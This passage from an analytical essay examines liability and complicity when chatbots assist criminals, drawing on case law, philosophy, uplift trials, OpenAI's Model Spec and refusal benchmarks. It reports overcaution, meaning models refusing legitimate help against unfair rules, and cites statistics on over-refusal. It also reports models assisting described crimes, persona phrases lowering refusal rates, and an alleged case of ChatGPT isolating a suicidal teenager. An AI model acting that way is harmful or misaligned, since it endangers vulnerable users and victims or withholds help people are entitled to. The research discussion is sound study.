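Aiding and abetting requires one person who both gave the help and had a culpable state of mind. When a chatbot helps a criminal, there may be no such person. The model writes the answers, but it is doubtful that it knows or intends anything, and it can't be put on trial. The developer's employees have usually never seen the conversation. This is probably why Joshi's lawyers chose negligence and product liability, which don't require anyone to have known about the user's plan.

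The gap would exist even if Ikner had announced his plan in the first message. Volokh's retired burglar is guilty because he knows what his friend is going to do. If the friend asks a chatbot instead, it may give him the same method, but no other person knows what he is going to do.

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Lemley and the computer scientist Tatsunori Hashimoto found many obstacles to holding developers liable for what their models write, but argued against giving AI blanket immunity. They also urged courts to consider which technical designs their rulings would reward.

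One way to narrow the gap is to ask whether the developer had notice. Volokh takes this approach to libel. A company doesn't know about each falsehood its chatbot invents, but if the victim reports one and the company does nothing to stop the chatbot repeating it, a court could find that the company knows. The same idea could apply to dangerous users. A possible example is the February 2026 attack in British Columbia, which killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the alleged attacker's account months earlier. According to a Wall Street Journal report recounted by NPR, OpenAI's systems had flagged the account's posts and worried staff considered telling the police, but the company decided against it. The alleged attacker then opened a second account.

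OpenAI could hardly claim that nobody there knew about those conversations. It could still argue that nobody there knew an attack was coming, and that deciding not to call the police isn't assistance. But if a flagged user came back and ChatGPT assisted him again, a notice rule could apply.

Under a notice rule, the developer that looks hardest for dangerous users runs the greatest risk of liability because it knows the most, while a competitor that never reviews a conversation runs none. Negligence law avoids this problem because a court can hold a company responsible for what it should have noticed. Volokh thinks ordinary negligence may be enough in some libel cases if the company could reasonably have designed its program to make fewer errors. But libel involves false statements, and Ikner seems to have received mostly accurate answers, which courts have been much less willing to punish.

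FIRE's position would leave most of the gap in place, since Tone opposes broad liability for fear that it would make models refuse too much. A negligence rule does push developers toward refusing too much. After a shooting, a jury sees the one user who attacked people and none of the thousands who asked the same questions for good reasons, so a developer that wanted to avoid liability would refuse them all.

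## How personal assistance differs morally from publication

A burglar could learn how to disable an alarm by reading a library book or by asking a chatbot about the house he has chosen. The facts might be identical, but the chatbot gives him personal assistance, which is help fitted to one person's situation and questions. This could be morally worse than publishing the book, either because it makes the burglary more likely to succeed or because it makes the helper more responsible for it. The helper can be more responsible even when the help is no more effective. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a man who has just said he plans a burglary is more to blame than one who sells it to a stranger who says nothing, although the crowbar works equally well for both buyers.

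### When a helper shares the blame

A person is complicit when he shares the blame for a wrong that somebody else commits. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz bases this blame on participation. Under his central principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". In *Causeless complicity* (2007), Kutz gives the example of a man who hands a burglar a spare set of tools in case the first set breaks. The man is an accomplice even if the burglar never needs the spare set.

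In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) count a helper as complicit if he contributes voluntarily and knows, or should have known, that he is contributing and that the act is wrong. He doesn't have to join in or want the crime. Someone who gives Sam a match, knowing that Sam will use it to kill, is complicit even if he would rather Sam didn't. The help does have to be of a kind that could make a difference, but the spare tools would probably pass that test too.

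The two theories differ over Volokh's retired burglar, who explains an alarm to a friend he hopes will give up the break-in. He clearly contributes to the crime, but it is less clear that he participates in it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen Kutz's principle to cover people who participate knowingly, which would help to reconcile the two theories on this case.

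Lepora and Goodin also offer a rough formula for how much blame a helper deserves. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, writes it as

blame = (*R* × *W* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*),

with the letters changed here to avoid confusion with the arithmetic of over-refusal. *R* is the helper's responsibility for his own act, *W* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is how much he contributed, and *S* is how far he shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint has an *R* of zero and so deserves no blame. A helper with no shared purpose can still deserve a lot, if he knowingly solves the hardest part of a murder.

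This standard for complicity is easy to meet. The publisher of a chemistry textbook should know that some reader will misuse it, so perhaps the publisher is complicit too. Lepora and Goodin can accept this, because they think contributing to a wrong is sometimes the right thing to do on balance. Calling a helper complicit means only that he needs a justification, and the textbook's publisher has an excellent justification.

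### What changes when the help is personal

A publisher rarely knows what any particular reader is planning, but a user may tell a chatbot outright. The federal bomb-making statute similarly distinguishes teaching the public from teaching a known person. Knowing about a plan mainly makes the helper more responsible, since he can no longer say he had no reason to suspect this listener. His knowledge doesn't make the information more effective, but a stated plan is evidence that harm is coming, so he should expect more harm from his answer than from the same sentence in a book.

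Volokh sees some value in a human's advice to a criminal friend, because it can express loyalty or affection and free speech law gives self-expression some weight. He thinks that weight disappears if the speaker knows the advice is unlikely to serve any purpose except a crime. A chatbot's answer to the same person probably lacks even this small value as self-expression.

Tailoring help to what a person lacks can greatly increase the harm. Suppose a crime has five steps, and a planner has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 10% chance of completing the fifth. His chance of completing the crime is about 7%. A manual that makes the four easy steps certain raises that chance to 10%. An answer that improves only the hard step, to 90%, raises it to 59%. A good manual might cover the hard step as well, but its author has to guess where each reader will get stuck. McHugh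 makes this contrast when she calls *Hit Man* an "inert object" that could not adapt to its readers. Tailored help also makes the helper more responsible, because it contributes more to the crime, as long as the helper knows or should know what the help is for.

Recommending a finished work to someone is different from writing something for that person. Tone describes a lawsuit over *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series about a teenager's suicide. The family of a girl who died by suicide argued that Netflix had used its data about individual users to target vulnerable children. The court rejected the claim, reasoning that "Without the content, there would be no claim." Netflix had recommended the same episodes that everyone else could watch, as a bookseller might recommend a novel, whereas a chatbot writes something new to address the user's own problem.

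Follow-up questions let a planner recover from his mistakes. If he misunderstands a book, he has to find another source, while a chatbot user can describe what went wrong and ask again. This makes success more likely, at least when the model's corrections are right. It also makes the helper more responsible, because each reply is a new chance to stop helping. In a short summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin grade a contribution partly by how close it is to the wrong and how often the helper makes it. Ten rounds of troubleshooting would usually score higher on both than one chapter of a manual.

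A person's questions can reveal a plan. A novelist may ask how her character would get through a window, but she has no reason to report that she tried it last night and the catch wouldn't move. Volokh mentions that a burglar who learns how much work a crime involves might be scared off, but he thinks this is too unlikely to matter when the speaker knows what the listener wants.

A private exchange also escapes public scrutiny. When a publisher releases a dangerous book, critics can attack it, the police can read it, and a lock company can fix the weakness it describes. Usually nobody outside a chat knows what the chatbot suggested. This matters most when the chatbot encourages someone to do something dangerous, because other people might have argued against it. McHugh describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents allege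 in their lawsuit that when Adam called his brother his best friend, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. They also allege that when he wanted to leave something in view that might lead them to stop him, ChatGPT told him not to.

A book can isolate its readers a little, but a personal helper can talk someone out of seeking help on a particular evening. The privacy of the conversation raises the likely harm. It also raises the helper's responsibility, since a friend who knows he is the only person listening should be more careful about what he says.

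The last difference is that a model, unlike a book, can refuse. Voinea, Register and colleagues, in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), compare novels, video games and chatbots to determine when their makers are responsible for harm. They ask whether a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen the harm and done something to prevent it. A novelist controls every word until publication but almost nothing afterwards. An AI company has less control over individual sentences, but it can monitor conversations for harmful patterns and change its product. For example, when the company behind the chatbot app Replika noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it updated them to reduce erotic role-play.

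Voinea and colleagues conclude that AI companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even though they can't predict every conversation. Their examples mostly involve companion chatbots and users in emotional trouble, but the reasoning also applies to crime. The ability to refuse increases responsibility for an answer without making the answer more dangerous. An author can say that the book had already been sold when someone misused it, but that excuse isn't available when a model could have refused.

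### A helper without intentions

Calling a chatbot "the helper" is odd because it may not know or want anything. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, *R* is zero for a helper that doesn't act voluntarily or could not have known what it was contributing to. If this is true of a model, the model is no more complicit than the crowbar. Kutz's principle would also require the model to intend to take part.

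The developer can still be complicit, but for building a system that would tell the burglar about the alarm and offering it to him, rather than for telling him itself. Its blame depends mostly on the "should have known" part of Lepora and Goodin's standard. If tests show that a model coaches self-declared burglars and the developer releases it unchanged, the developer is contributing knowingly. If it never ran such tests, its ignorance may be its own fault. If it tested carefully and the model fails once in a way that nobody could reasonably have predicted, the developer may deserve no blame, even though that burglar got just as much help.

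Kutz's theory is more useful for judging the developer's employees. Pauer-Studer describes Kutz's example of an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also uses them to make land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit despite having doubts about the company's aims. Similarly, an employee who trains a model to be more helpful may share the blame if the company wrongly ignores misuse, even if no particular crime depended on that employee's work.

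Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on whether such people can sincerely keep up their excuses, since some are very good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether the employee's description of the job as harmless makes sense given what the organization does and values. An employee whose managers reward him for removing every refusal could hardly say that misuse has nothing to do with his work.

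There may still be no one responsible for some of what a chatbot says. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that assertions and promises normally create commitments between people, and that treating a chatbot as somebody's proxy doesn't explain who is committed by its words. This matters to a customer who relies on a chatbot's promise of a refund. It matters less to the victim of a burglary that a chatbot helped with, who objects that somebody should have prevented the help, whether or not anyone is committed by what the chatbot said.

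### The case for treating answers like publications

Most of what makes personal help dangerous also makes it valuable. A patient can tell a chatbot which medicines she takes, ask whether any interact badly, and then ask about the part of the answer she didn't understand. A medical encyclopedia is much less useful to her. If personal help makes both the benefit *B* and the harm *H* in the arithmetic of over-refusal ten times as large, the refusal threshold stays the same. Personal help justifies a stricter threshold only if it multiplies the harm by more than it multiplies the benefit.

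Personal assistance often helps criminals more than lawful users when the lawful users want to understand something and the criminals need to carry it out. A homeowner can learn most of what she needs from a general account of how alarms fail. Ten rounds of troubleshooting on one alarm add little for her, unless she has locked herself out of her own system, but they help a burglar a great deal. With medicines, lawful users need personalized details just as much as poisoners do, so a developer has less reason to withhold them.

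A librarian is a good model for the ordinary case. Someone who asks a librarian for a book on locks gets it without having to explain why, which spares many innocent people embarrassment and suspicion. A chatbot should treat the same question the same way. But a librarian hands over a text that someone else wrote for the public, and doesn't usually stay to help the reader use it on a neighbor's door. If the reader says he wants to break into the neighbor's house tonight, a decent librarian will stop looking for the book. The comparison therefore supports answering without asking for reasons, but it doesn't support continuing to help after a user has volunteered a bad reason.

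Tone prefers to compare a chatbot with a stranger who gives advice. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, where he drowned. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the operator had no duty to protect him from the taunts, because a mentally competent adult can decide for himself how to respond to another person's words. This is hard to accept as a moral judgment on the operator. Even as a legal rule, it fits crime badly, because a burglar's victim never hears the advice given to the burglar and so can't choose to ignore it, as the visitor could have ignored the taunts.

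Tone makes an exception for "informed collaboration", such as coaching a bank robber, but argues that a developer has much less reason to foresee an attack on a particular building than the publisher of a guide to attacking it does. That is true when the developer releases the model, but once a user names the building, the system has the relevant information, even if no employee sees it.

Looking for bad intentions can also intrude on users' privacy. McHugh describes a 1965 case in which Corliss Lamont, a left-wing activist, sued the postmaster general because officials were inspecting his mail from abroad for communist propaganda. The Supreme Court sided with him. People may avoid lawful but sensitive subjects if they think somebody is checking what they read or what they ask a chatbot. However, a model has to process a message to answer it, so refusing because of the message's content doesn't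 expose the user to anyone. Storing conversations, having staff read them, and reporting users harm privacy more.

One could also argue that a chatbot's answers are not personal, because the same model serves everyone and its answer to a question is in effect available to anyone who would ask it. This is why some AI companies have their models imagine everybody who might send a given message. The argument seems right for a bare question such as "How do burglar alarms work?", where the answer is much like a page in a book.

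The audience for an AI model's reply shrinks as the conversation becomes more specific. Suppose 100,000 people ask how alarms work and 20 of them are planning a burglary. Perhaps only 30 of the 100,000 would go on to identify a neighbor's alarm, mention when the neighbor is away, and ask how to silence it. If 15 of those 30 are planning a burglary, the reply is like a pamphlet for 30 readers, half of them would-be burglars. Few publishers have ever had an audience in which so large a share were planning a crime, since even the murder manual *Hit Man* was bought mostly by curious people.

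A developer can therefore think of answers as publications and still treat personal help more strictly, provided it counts the people who would send the whole conversation rather than just the last question. Thinking this way also shows why mistakes matter so much, since a model that is too willing to help can assist every burglar who finds that weakness, whereas a retired burglar with the same fault may assist one friend. A model that is too suspicious will turn away far more homeowners than one nervous locksmith could.

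### "The information is already public"

After the Florida State shooting, OpenAI said ChatGPT's answers contained facts anyone could find in public sources. Volokh takes this kind of argument seriously because he thinks any restriction on crime-facilitating speech has to distinguish substantial help from trivial help. Detailed or surprising information usually helps a criminal more than general or obvious information. Criminals already know, for example, that it is easier to get away with murder if nobody finds the body. A ban on saying so would prevent almost no crime but would cover a huge number of novels, news reports and ordinary conversations.

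Some criminal laws already made this distinction when Volokh wrote in 2005. He found six American jurisdictions that explicitly defined a crime of "criminal facilitation", and three of them required the help to be substantial. Under North Dakota's law, courts had to consider whether the criminal could readily and lawfully have got the same goods or services from someone else. Volokh admits that people will disagree about what is general or obvious, so some speakers will be too cautious and others not cautious enough.

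Availability matters because removing one copy of a text achieves little if a criminal can easily find another. Volokh found the text of *Hit Man* through the first result of a simple web search, and seven more copies through a second search. He thought that finding a copy took only a little effort, which most would-be criminals would be willing to make.

The argument that information is already public is strong when a model would only repeat a well-known text, but weaker when the model does work that no single source has done. A chatbot that pieces together a woman's address and daily routine from old photographs and posts may give a stalker something that no website contains, even though every clue is public. Judge Warren made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb when he contrasted scattered hints with one accurate account. A model can also help a user who cannot find a public fact or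 does not know which of several conflicting versions to trust.

Even if the user would have got the information anyway, Kutz thinks a helper can be complicit. His main example is the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending brutal interrogation methods after September 11, 2001. He thinks much of the abuse would probably have happened without the lawyers, but that its wrongness still taints them. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* argues instead that nobody shares responsibility for an event without being causally involved in it.

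Katz points out that Lepora and Goodin's causal definition raises an awkward question about shoppers who buy from a company that does wrong, since one purchase may change nothing. Some philosophers answer that the shopper still knowingly joins in the wrong, but Katz finds it hard to see a purchase as joining in anything. It is also hard to see answering a question from the public as joining in whatever crime the user may have in mind, but helping somebody who has described the crime looks much more like joining in.

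A developer can mostly avoid taking sides. If a user has announced a serious crime, refusing does almost no harm to lawful users, so even a small chance that he would not have found the answer elsewhere justifies it. If he has given no sign of a plan, the model isn't knowingly helping with a crime, and the main question is how much uplift the answer would provide.

### What uplift experiments have found

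Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group internet access and another group internet access plus an AI model. Both groups can then find anything public, so a difference between them shows what the model adds.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to the two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content. The assessors who judged success did not know who had used AI.

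The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only nine successes, the trial could have missed even a fairly large effect. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

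Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong technical details, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, people in the AI group came to think less of the models' help, while people without AI increasingly believed that it would have helped them.

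The gains were much larger on written and computer-based problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only internet access. AI raised overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, and it raised the average score on one virology test from 0.051 to 0.277. The exception was a long-form virology test, where the internet-only group scored slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534), but the difference was too small to mean much.

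These results count against a simple version of the "already public" argument. Both groups had the internet, yet the people with a model solved many more of the written problems. Much of that advantage disappeared in the laboratory, probably because answering a question is only part of carrying out a long procedure by hand. The written tests may be the better guide for crimes that consist mostly of writing or computer work, such as fraud.

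Both studies provide only limited evidence about what today's models add. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and the other study came out in February 2026, so both used models older than the current ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people have had more practice using them. The participants were also ordinary volunteers, and a determined criminal might have more skill or time.

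A modest uplift can still be a strong reason to refuse if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose AI makes success 1.4 times as likely for both a burglar and someone trying to build a biological weapon. If the burglar's chance rises from 50% to 70%, five attempts lead to one extra burglary on average. If the weapon builder's chance rises from one in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000, and success would kill 20,000 people, each attempt leads to eight extra expected deaths. A trial with 153 people could not detect the increase in the weapon builder's chance.

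## What AI companies' rules say and how models respond in tests

Nobody has good measurements of how much today's models help criminals, so AI developers have to set their refusal thresholds largely by judgment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains many of the company's choices with sample requests and replies. The October 27, 2025 version is not the newest, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* suggests that the updates of December 2025 and August 2026 mostly concerned teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and how models describe their own abilities.

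Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule during a conversation, but users can change many of the defaults. A user can ask the model to insult him, because the rule against abuse is a default, but no request can override the rule against helping him make a bomb. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its fixed rules mostly cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking, and attempts to undermine this order of authority.

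### When a user reveals a plan

Under one root rule in the Model Spec, the model should refuse to help a user who indicates that he intends something illicit, even if it would give the same information in another context. The Model Spec gives the example of a user who says he wants to build a spherical bomb and asks for its volume so that he can buy enough explosives. The model should refuse, and its refusal shouldn't include the formula for the volume of a sphere. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb without suggesting that he wants to build one, the model should answer him.

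Any geometry textbook contains the formula, so the refusal hardly slows the first user down. OpenAI justifies the refusal by saying that helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". This is closer to Kutz's view, that a helper can share the blame without making any difference, than to weighing the harm refusals prevent against the legitimate requests they block. The rule also has a practical justification, because a model that tried to separate the trivial parts of a bomb plan from the important ones would sometimes get it wrong, and people with no such plan lose almost nothing when it refuses the whole request.

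The closest legal parallel to OpenAI's rule is the knowledge offense in the federal bomb-making statute, which also depends on what the speaker knows about the recipient's plans. The statute covers only federal crimes of violence, whereas OpenAI's rule makes no exception for petty offenses. Read literally, the rule would require the model to refuse walking directions to someone who says he plans to jaywalk.

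If a user's intent is unclear, the model should assume it is good and usually help. It should never ask what the user intends in order to decide whether to refuse. The question would rarely catch criminals, who could lie, and it would make honest users justify themselves.

Under OpenAI's rules, the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, without detailed instructions. A thief can therefore get the list of methods by posing as a shopkeeper. OpenAI admits that this is "not ideal" and treats it as misuse, which it may punish by acting against the user's account. Social media companies similarly serve everyone and remove the abusers they find, but here OpenAI's own model wrote the list.

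A user may also reveal a wish to hurt someone without asking for help, for example by writing only that he wants to shoot someone. Under the Model Spec, a bare refusal is a minor fault in this case, and a better reply suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional, which at least tries to dissuade him.

### Detail, severity and public information

The Model Spec forbids "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. For dual-use information, the model should give neutral facts but leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights that could increase the risk. It can describe an illegal drug and its dangers, for example, but not give a recipe with quantities and temperatures.

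The Fourth Circuit also gave a lot of weight to detail in the *Hit Man* case, but it meant to spare news reporters and novelists. OpenAI's ban, by contrast, has no exception for informational or historical questions, so a historian of the drug trade gets the same partial answer as a drug maker. The historian probably loses little, since a history seldom needs a working recipe. The ban on strategic insights matters too, because Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers without a procedure were often unsafe.

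OpenAI names biological and nuclear weapons, terrorism and acts of violence among the severe harms that its models should never facilitate. But the root rule that forbids help with weapons of mass destruction also forbids the drug recipe, so OpenAI's fixed limit is much wider than Volokh's exception for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths. A model has much more reason to ignore a user's explanation when the request is about a nuclear weapon than when it is about a drug, but a fixed limit this wide requires the model to ignore the explanation in both cases.

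Even the ban on weapon instructions has an exception for text that the user already has. The model may translate, summarize or correct the grammar of dangerous material that a user pastes into the chat. It may not fill in missing steps, correct a harmful procedure, or fetch the material from a link. OpenAI reasons that the added risk is minimal, since the user already has the text and many other tools can do the same work. This argument about uplift is usually a good one, but it is weakest for a weapon manual in a language the user can't read, because a translation could make the manual usable.

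Under OpenAI's Model Spec, information isn't exempt from restrictions just because it is publicly available, even though OpenAI cited public availability after the Florida State University shooting. The model should withhold a detailed drug recipe whether or not a library has it. The model should also decline to give out private information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". For example, it can give a user the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal cell number. This protects people from a stalker who could find each detail himself, but only with effort.

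OpenAI's rules restrict advocacy more than courts do. The model must not praise violent extremist groups or write a recruitment pamphlet for ISIS, although *Brandenburg* would protect much of what the pamphlet might say. Adding a disclaimer doesn't help, just as "For academic study only!" did not help Paladin. The model can still explain what ISIS is and how extremist propaganda works. OpenAI said in February 2025 that an earlier version of the rules embraced the freedom to explore and debate controversial topics, while still forbidding detailed instructions for a bomb.

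### Judging the answer or the audience

In September 2025, OpenAI added safe completions to the Model Spec. This approach grades a model's reply rather than the user's apparent intent. The model should say what it won't provide and offer whatever it safely can. For instance, someone who asks how to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim should get no help with the forgery, but should be told how to appeal the insurer's decision.

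Another of the Model Spec's examples is less convincing. A user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, and the model refuses but offers to explain how engineers approach remote activation in safe fields such as robotics. Few people who ask how to build a bomb want that explanation, and some of the general engineering might still be useful to a bomber. The Model Spec reserves flat refusals for requests it treats as malicious, such as one for help multiplying a dangerous pathogen.

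Judging the model's reply resembles Volokh's approach to publications, which considers what a text can do rather than what its author wanted. OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows a user's full intent or what will happen to its answer. But intent still matters to the company, since a user who reveals a harmful plan still gets a refusal.

Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its model Claude should act and why, instead advises Claude to consider the full range of people who might send a message. This resembles how courts treat a publisher with a mixed audience, and it takes into account how many legitimate requests a refusal would block.

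Suppose many people tell a chatbot they are building a spherical bomb and ask for its volume. Most are probably joking or testing the model. The formula would give the few real bombers almost no help, so someone who considers only the whole audience would hardly care whether the model answers. OpenAI's rule requires the model to refuse. If the users had asked for a missing step in making the explosive, the model would refuse under both approaches. The approaches differ mainly in the cases where the choice matters least, when the stated purpose is terrible but the answer is trivial.

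Responding to a stated plan is easier for a model than considering an unknown audience, because the plan is definite.

### How often models help with described crimes

In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to requests for help with crimes taken from court records. Their benchmark, EVIL, contains 5,747 requests, 2,842 based on Chinese judgments and 2,905 on American ones, and covers 269 types of offense.

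To build it, they had an AI model turn the facts of each judgment, such as a Chinese one about smuggling rice, into an informal first-person story. Legal experts drew up 50 kinds of criminal intent, 25 for each country, such as preparing tools or falsely claiming that the victim consented. The model then wrote a question that fitted the story and a randomly chosen intent. Wang and colleagues checked 300 requests from each country by hand and found more than 90% were coherent, unlawful and faithful to the intended context.

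Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the replies on narrow questions, such as whether a reply gave any assistance. It agreed with human raters more than 96% of the time. A reply was safe if it gave no help with the illicit request. To count as "responsible", a reply had to warn about the consequences and suggest a lawful alternative.

The table gives results from Wang and colleagues for six of the ten models.

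| Model | Safe replies, Chinese cases | Safe replies, US cases | Responsible replies, US cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 82.7% | 84.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| o3-mini | 60.4% | 71.4% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 57.2% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| Magistral | 14.5% | 25.1% | 17.1% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to the models people use now. The results still show how misleading a single score can be. Llama-3.1 scored highest for safety on the American cases, but mostly by giving brief refusals without explanation, and a program that refused every message would have scored 100%.

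The models were more careful with violent crimes. GPT-4o's safety rate was 8 to 18 percentage points higher for violent crimes than for others in the Chinese cases, and 4 to 12 points higher in the American cases. The Chinese judgments also recorded prison sentences, and both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave safer replies in cases with longer sentences. In both countries, the average safety rate was below 60% for drug offenses, smuggling, disorderly conduct and illegal gambling, and below 50% for harboring offenders.

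Wang and colleagues call this a structural weakness, because the lesser crimes are far more common. A model should worry less about gambling than about murder, but that justifies less of this behavior than it seems to. The users in EVIL have already described their crimes, so hardly any lawful users would lose anything from a refusal, and even a fairly small harm is enough reason to refuse. The argument from lesser harm is strongest for offenses so petty that preventing them does little good, and drug dealing and smuggling often aren't petty.

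Models were also more willing to help with deceptive excuses after a crime than with the crime itself. For o3-mini, the gap in the American cases was 14 to 21 points. Perhaps the models mistook these requests for ordinary legal questions. A defendant has good reason to ask what counts as self-defense, and a model should tell him. But inventing a false self-defense story for someone who has admitted an unprovoked attack helps conceal a crime, and few lawful users need that help.

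A good threshold also shouldn't depend on details unrelated to harm. To test this, Wang and colleagues added phrases such as "As an elderly person" to the same requests. In the Chinese cases, GPT-4o gave safe replies to elderly users about 4 to 7 percentage points less often than to young adults. In the American cases, both GPT-4o and o3-mini helped with illicit requests more often when users identified themselves as non-white than when they identified themselves as white. Most of these gaps are small, but they make the threshold less fair, and criminals could exploit them by lying about their age or race.

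Training on existing safety data didn't reliably make models safer. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.1, on popular safety datasets. Training the models to imitate sample answers significantly reduced safety for Llama-3.1 in both countries' cases and for Qwen-3 in the Chinese cases. Training on comparisons between better and worse answers worked somewhat better, but the gains were inconsistent. Large developers have their own data and methods, so this is weak evidence about their products. But it suggests that training a model to refuse one set of dangerous prompts may not prepare it for the crimes that ordinary courts commonly handle.

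### Refusing to help people break bad rules

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested for the opposite failure, where models refuse to help people get around rules that don't deserve obedience. Examples include a housing policy that discriminates against families and a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. In another case, a journalist wants to evade an authoritarian government's censorship.

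The 1,290 invented cases involve 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs. In some, the authority has no right to make the rule. In others, the rule itself is indefensible, the authority applies it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason to break it. A control group contains fair rules that a model should not help anyone evade. An AI judge rejected cases in which a reasonable person could defend the supposedly bad rule.

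Pattison and colleagues tested 18 model configurations from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. An AI judge sorted the replies. In 19,430 evaluations of requests to evade bad rules, the models gave actionable help 24.6% of the time. They helped evade fair rules 4.2% of the time, so they were at least somewhat sensitive to the difference.

The danger of the information explains only part of the models' failure to help. In more than half of the bad-rule cases, the checks suggested that a useful answer would need risky knowledge, such as how to get past a security system. But the models also failed to help in 59.6% of the other cases. They often saw the problem with the rule, too. According to the judge, the models considered whether the rule deserved obedience in 56.5% of their unhelpful replies. That figure is probably too high, since human reviewers found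 that the judge gave models too much credit for this.

Models varied widely in how often they helped users evade bad rules. The five GPT-5.4 configurations gave actionable help between 7.7% and 10.8% of the time. Grok 4 did so 58.0% of the time, but it also helped evade a third of the fair rules, so it was mostly more permissive and only partly better at telling good rules from bad ones. Pattison and colleagues judged that Gemini and Claude did best, although no model combined a lot of help against bad rules with little help against fair ones.

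The headline figure understates how useful the models were. A reply counted as unhelpful if the user still couldn't do the forbidden thing, even if it offered sympathy, general information or a legal route. A tenant who learns how to challenge a discriminatory policy may be better off than one who learns how to hide a child from the landlord. The cases were designed to be unlike requests for help with a complaint, so models got little credit for offering that kind of help, which many people could use.

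A model also gets only one side of a real dispute. Pattison and colleagues wrote the facts, so they knew when a rule was unfair, but a user who calls his landlord's rule discriminatory may be wrong or lying. Suppose one user in five misdescribes the rule. If evading a fair rule does $200 of harm and evading an unfair one brings $100 of benefit, helping five users brings $400 of benefit and $200 of harm on average, so the model should help. If a false story could lead to someone's death, the same error rate would be far too high.

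Most rules of a club, a landlord or an employer aren't criminal laws, so helping someone break them isn't crime-facilitating speech. The law of aiding and abetting usually wouldn't apply, though contract or other civil law might. A model that refuses because the user mentioned breaking such a rule is stricter than the courts in an area where the stakes are usually lower. Evading censorship in an authoritarian country, however, may well be a crime there. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's models should operate within applicable law, including local law in some deployments, but also uphold human rights, so the Spec doesn't give a simple answer for the journalist.

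### A high score and a good threshold

EVIL and *Blind Refusal* tested mostly different models on very different requests, so their results can't show that any one model helps criminals too much and rule-breakers too little. Researchers also disagree about whether reducing one kind of error increases the other. Pattison and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Cui and others, which found a correlation of 0.89 between safety and refusals of harmless prompts across 32 models. The 2026 audit in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation across 21 models. Newer models may be better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which could explain the difference, but so could the studies' different prompts and scoring.

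Both benchmarks count every reply equally, whereas the arithmetic of over-refusal weights replies by their consequences. In a test with 90 requests about illegal gambling and 10 about murder, a model that wrongly helps with 10 of the gambling requests and a model that helps with all 10 murder requests would both score 90%. If each gambling answer does $100 of harm, the first model does $1,000 of harm. If each murder answer raises the chance of a death by one percentage point, and a death again counts as a loss of $10 million, the second does $1 million of expected harm.

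In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of scenarios that check whether its models follow the Model Spec, and reported broad improvement over time. Such tests help a company find out whether training worked. But if a rule is too strict, a model can score higher by refusing more people who should have had an answer.

To judge whether a refusal threshold is in the right place, researchers would need at least rough estimates of how much refusals hinder legitimate users, how much unsafe replies help dangerous ones, and how common each kind of user is. They could ask novelists and security staff whether a partial answer was good enough, and ask experts which missing steps an unsafe reply supplied. Uplift experiments could check some of those judgments. The mix of users would be the hardest to estimate, because only the developer has the conversations, and even the developer seldom learns what users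 did next.

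## A refusal rule drawn from the cases, applied to sample requests

The courts' tests depend on different facts, so developers have no single legal test to copy into a refusal rule. The table compares the main tests with Volokh's proposal for crime-facilitating speech.

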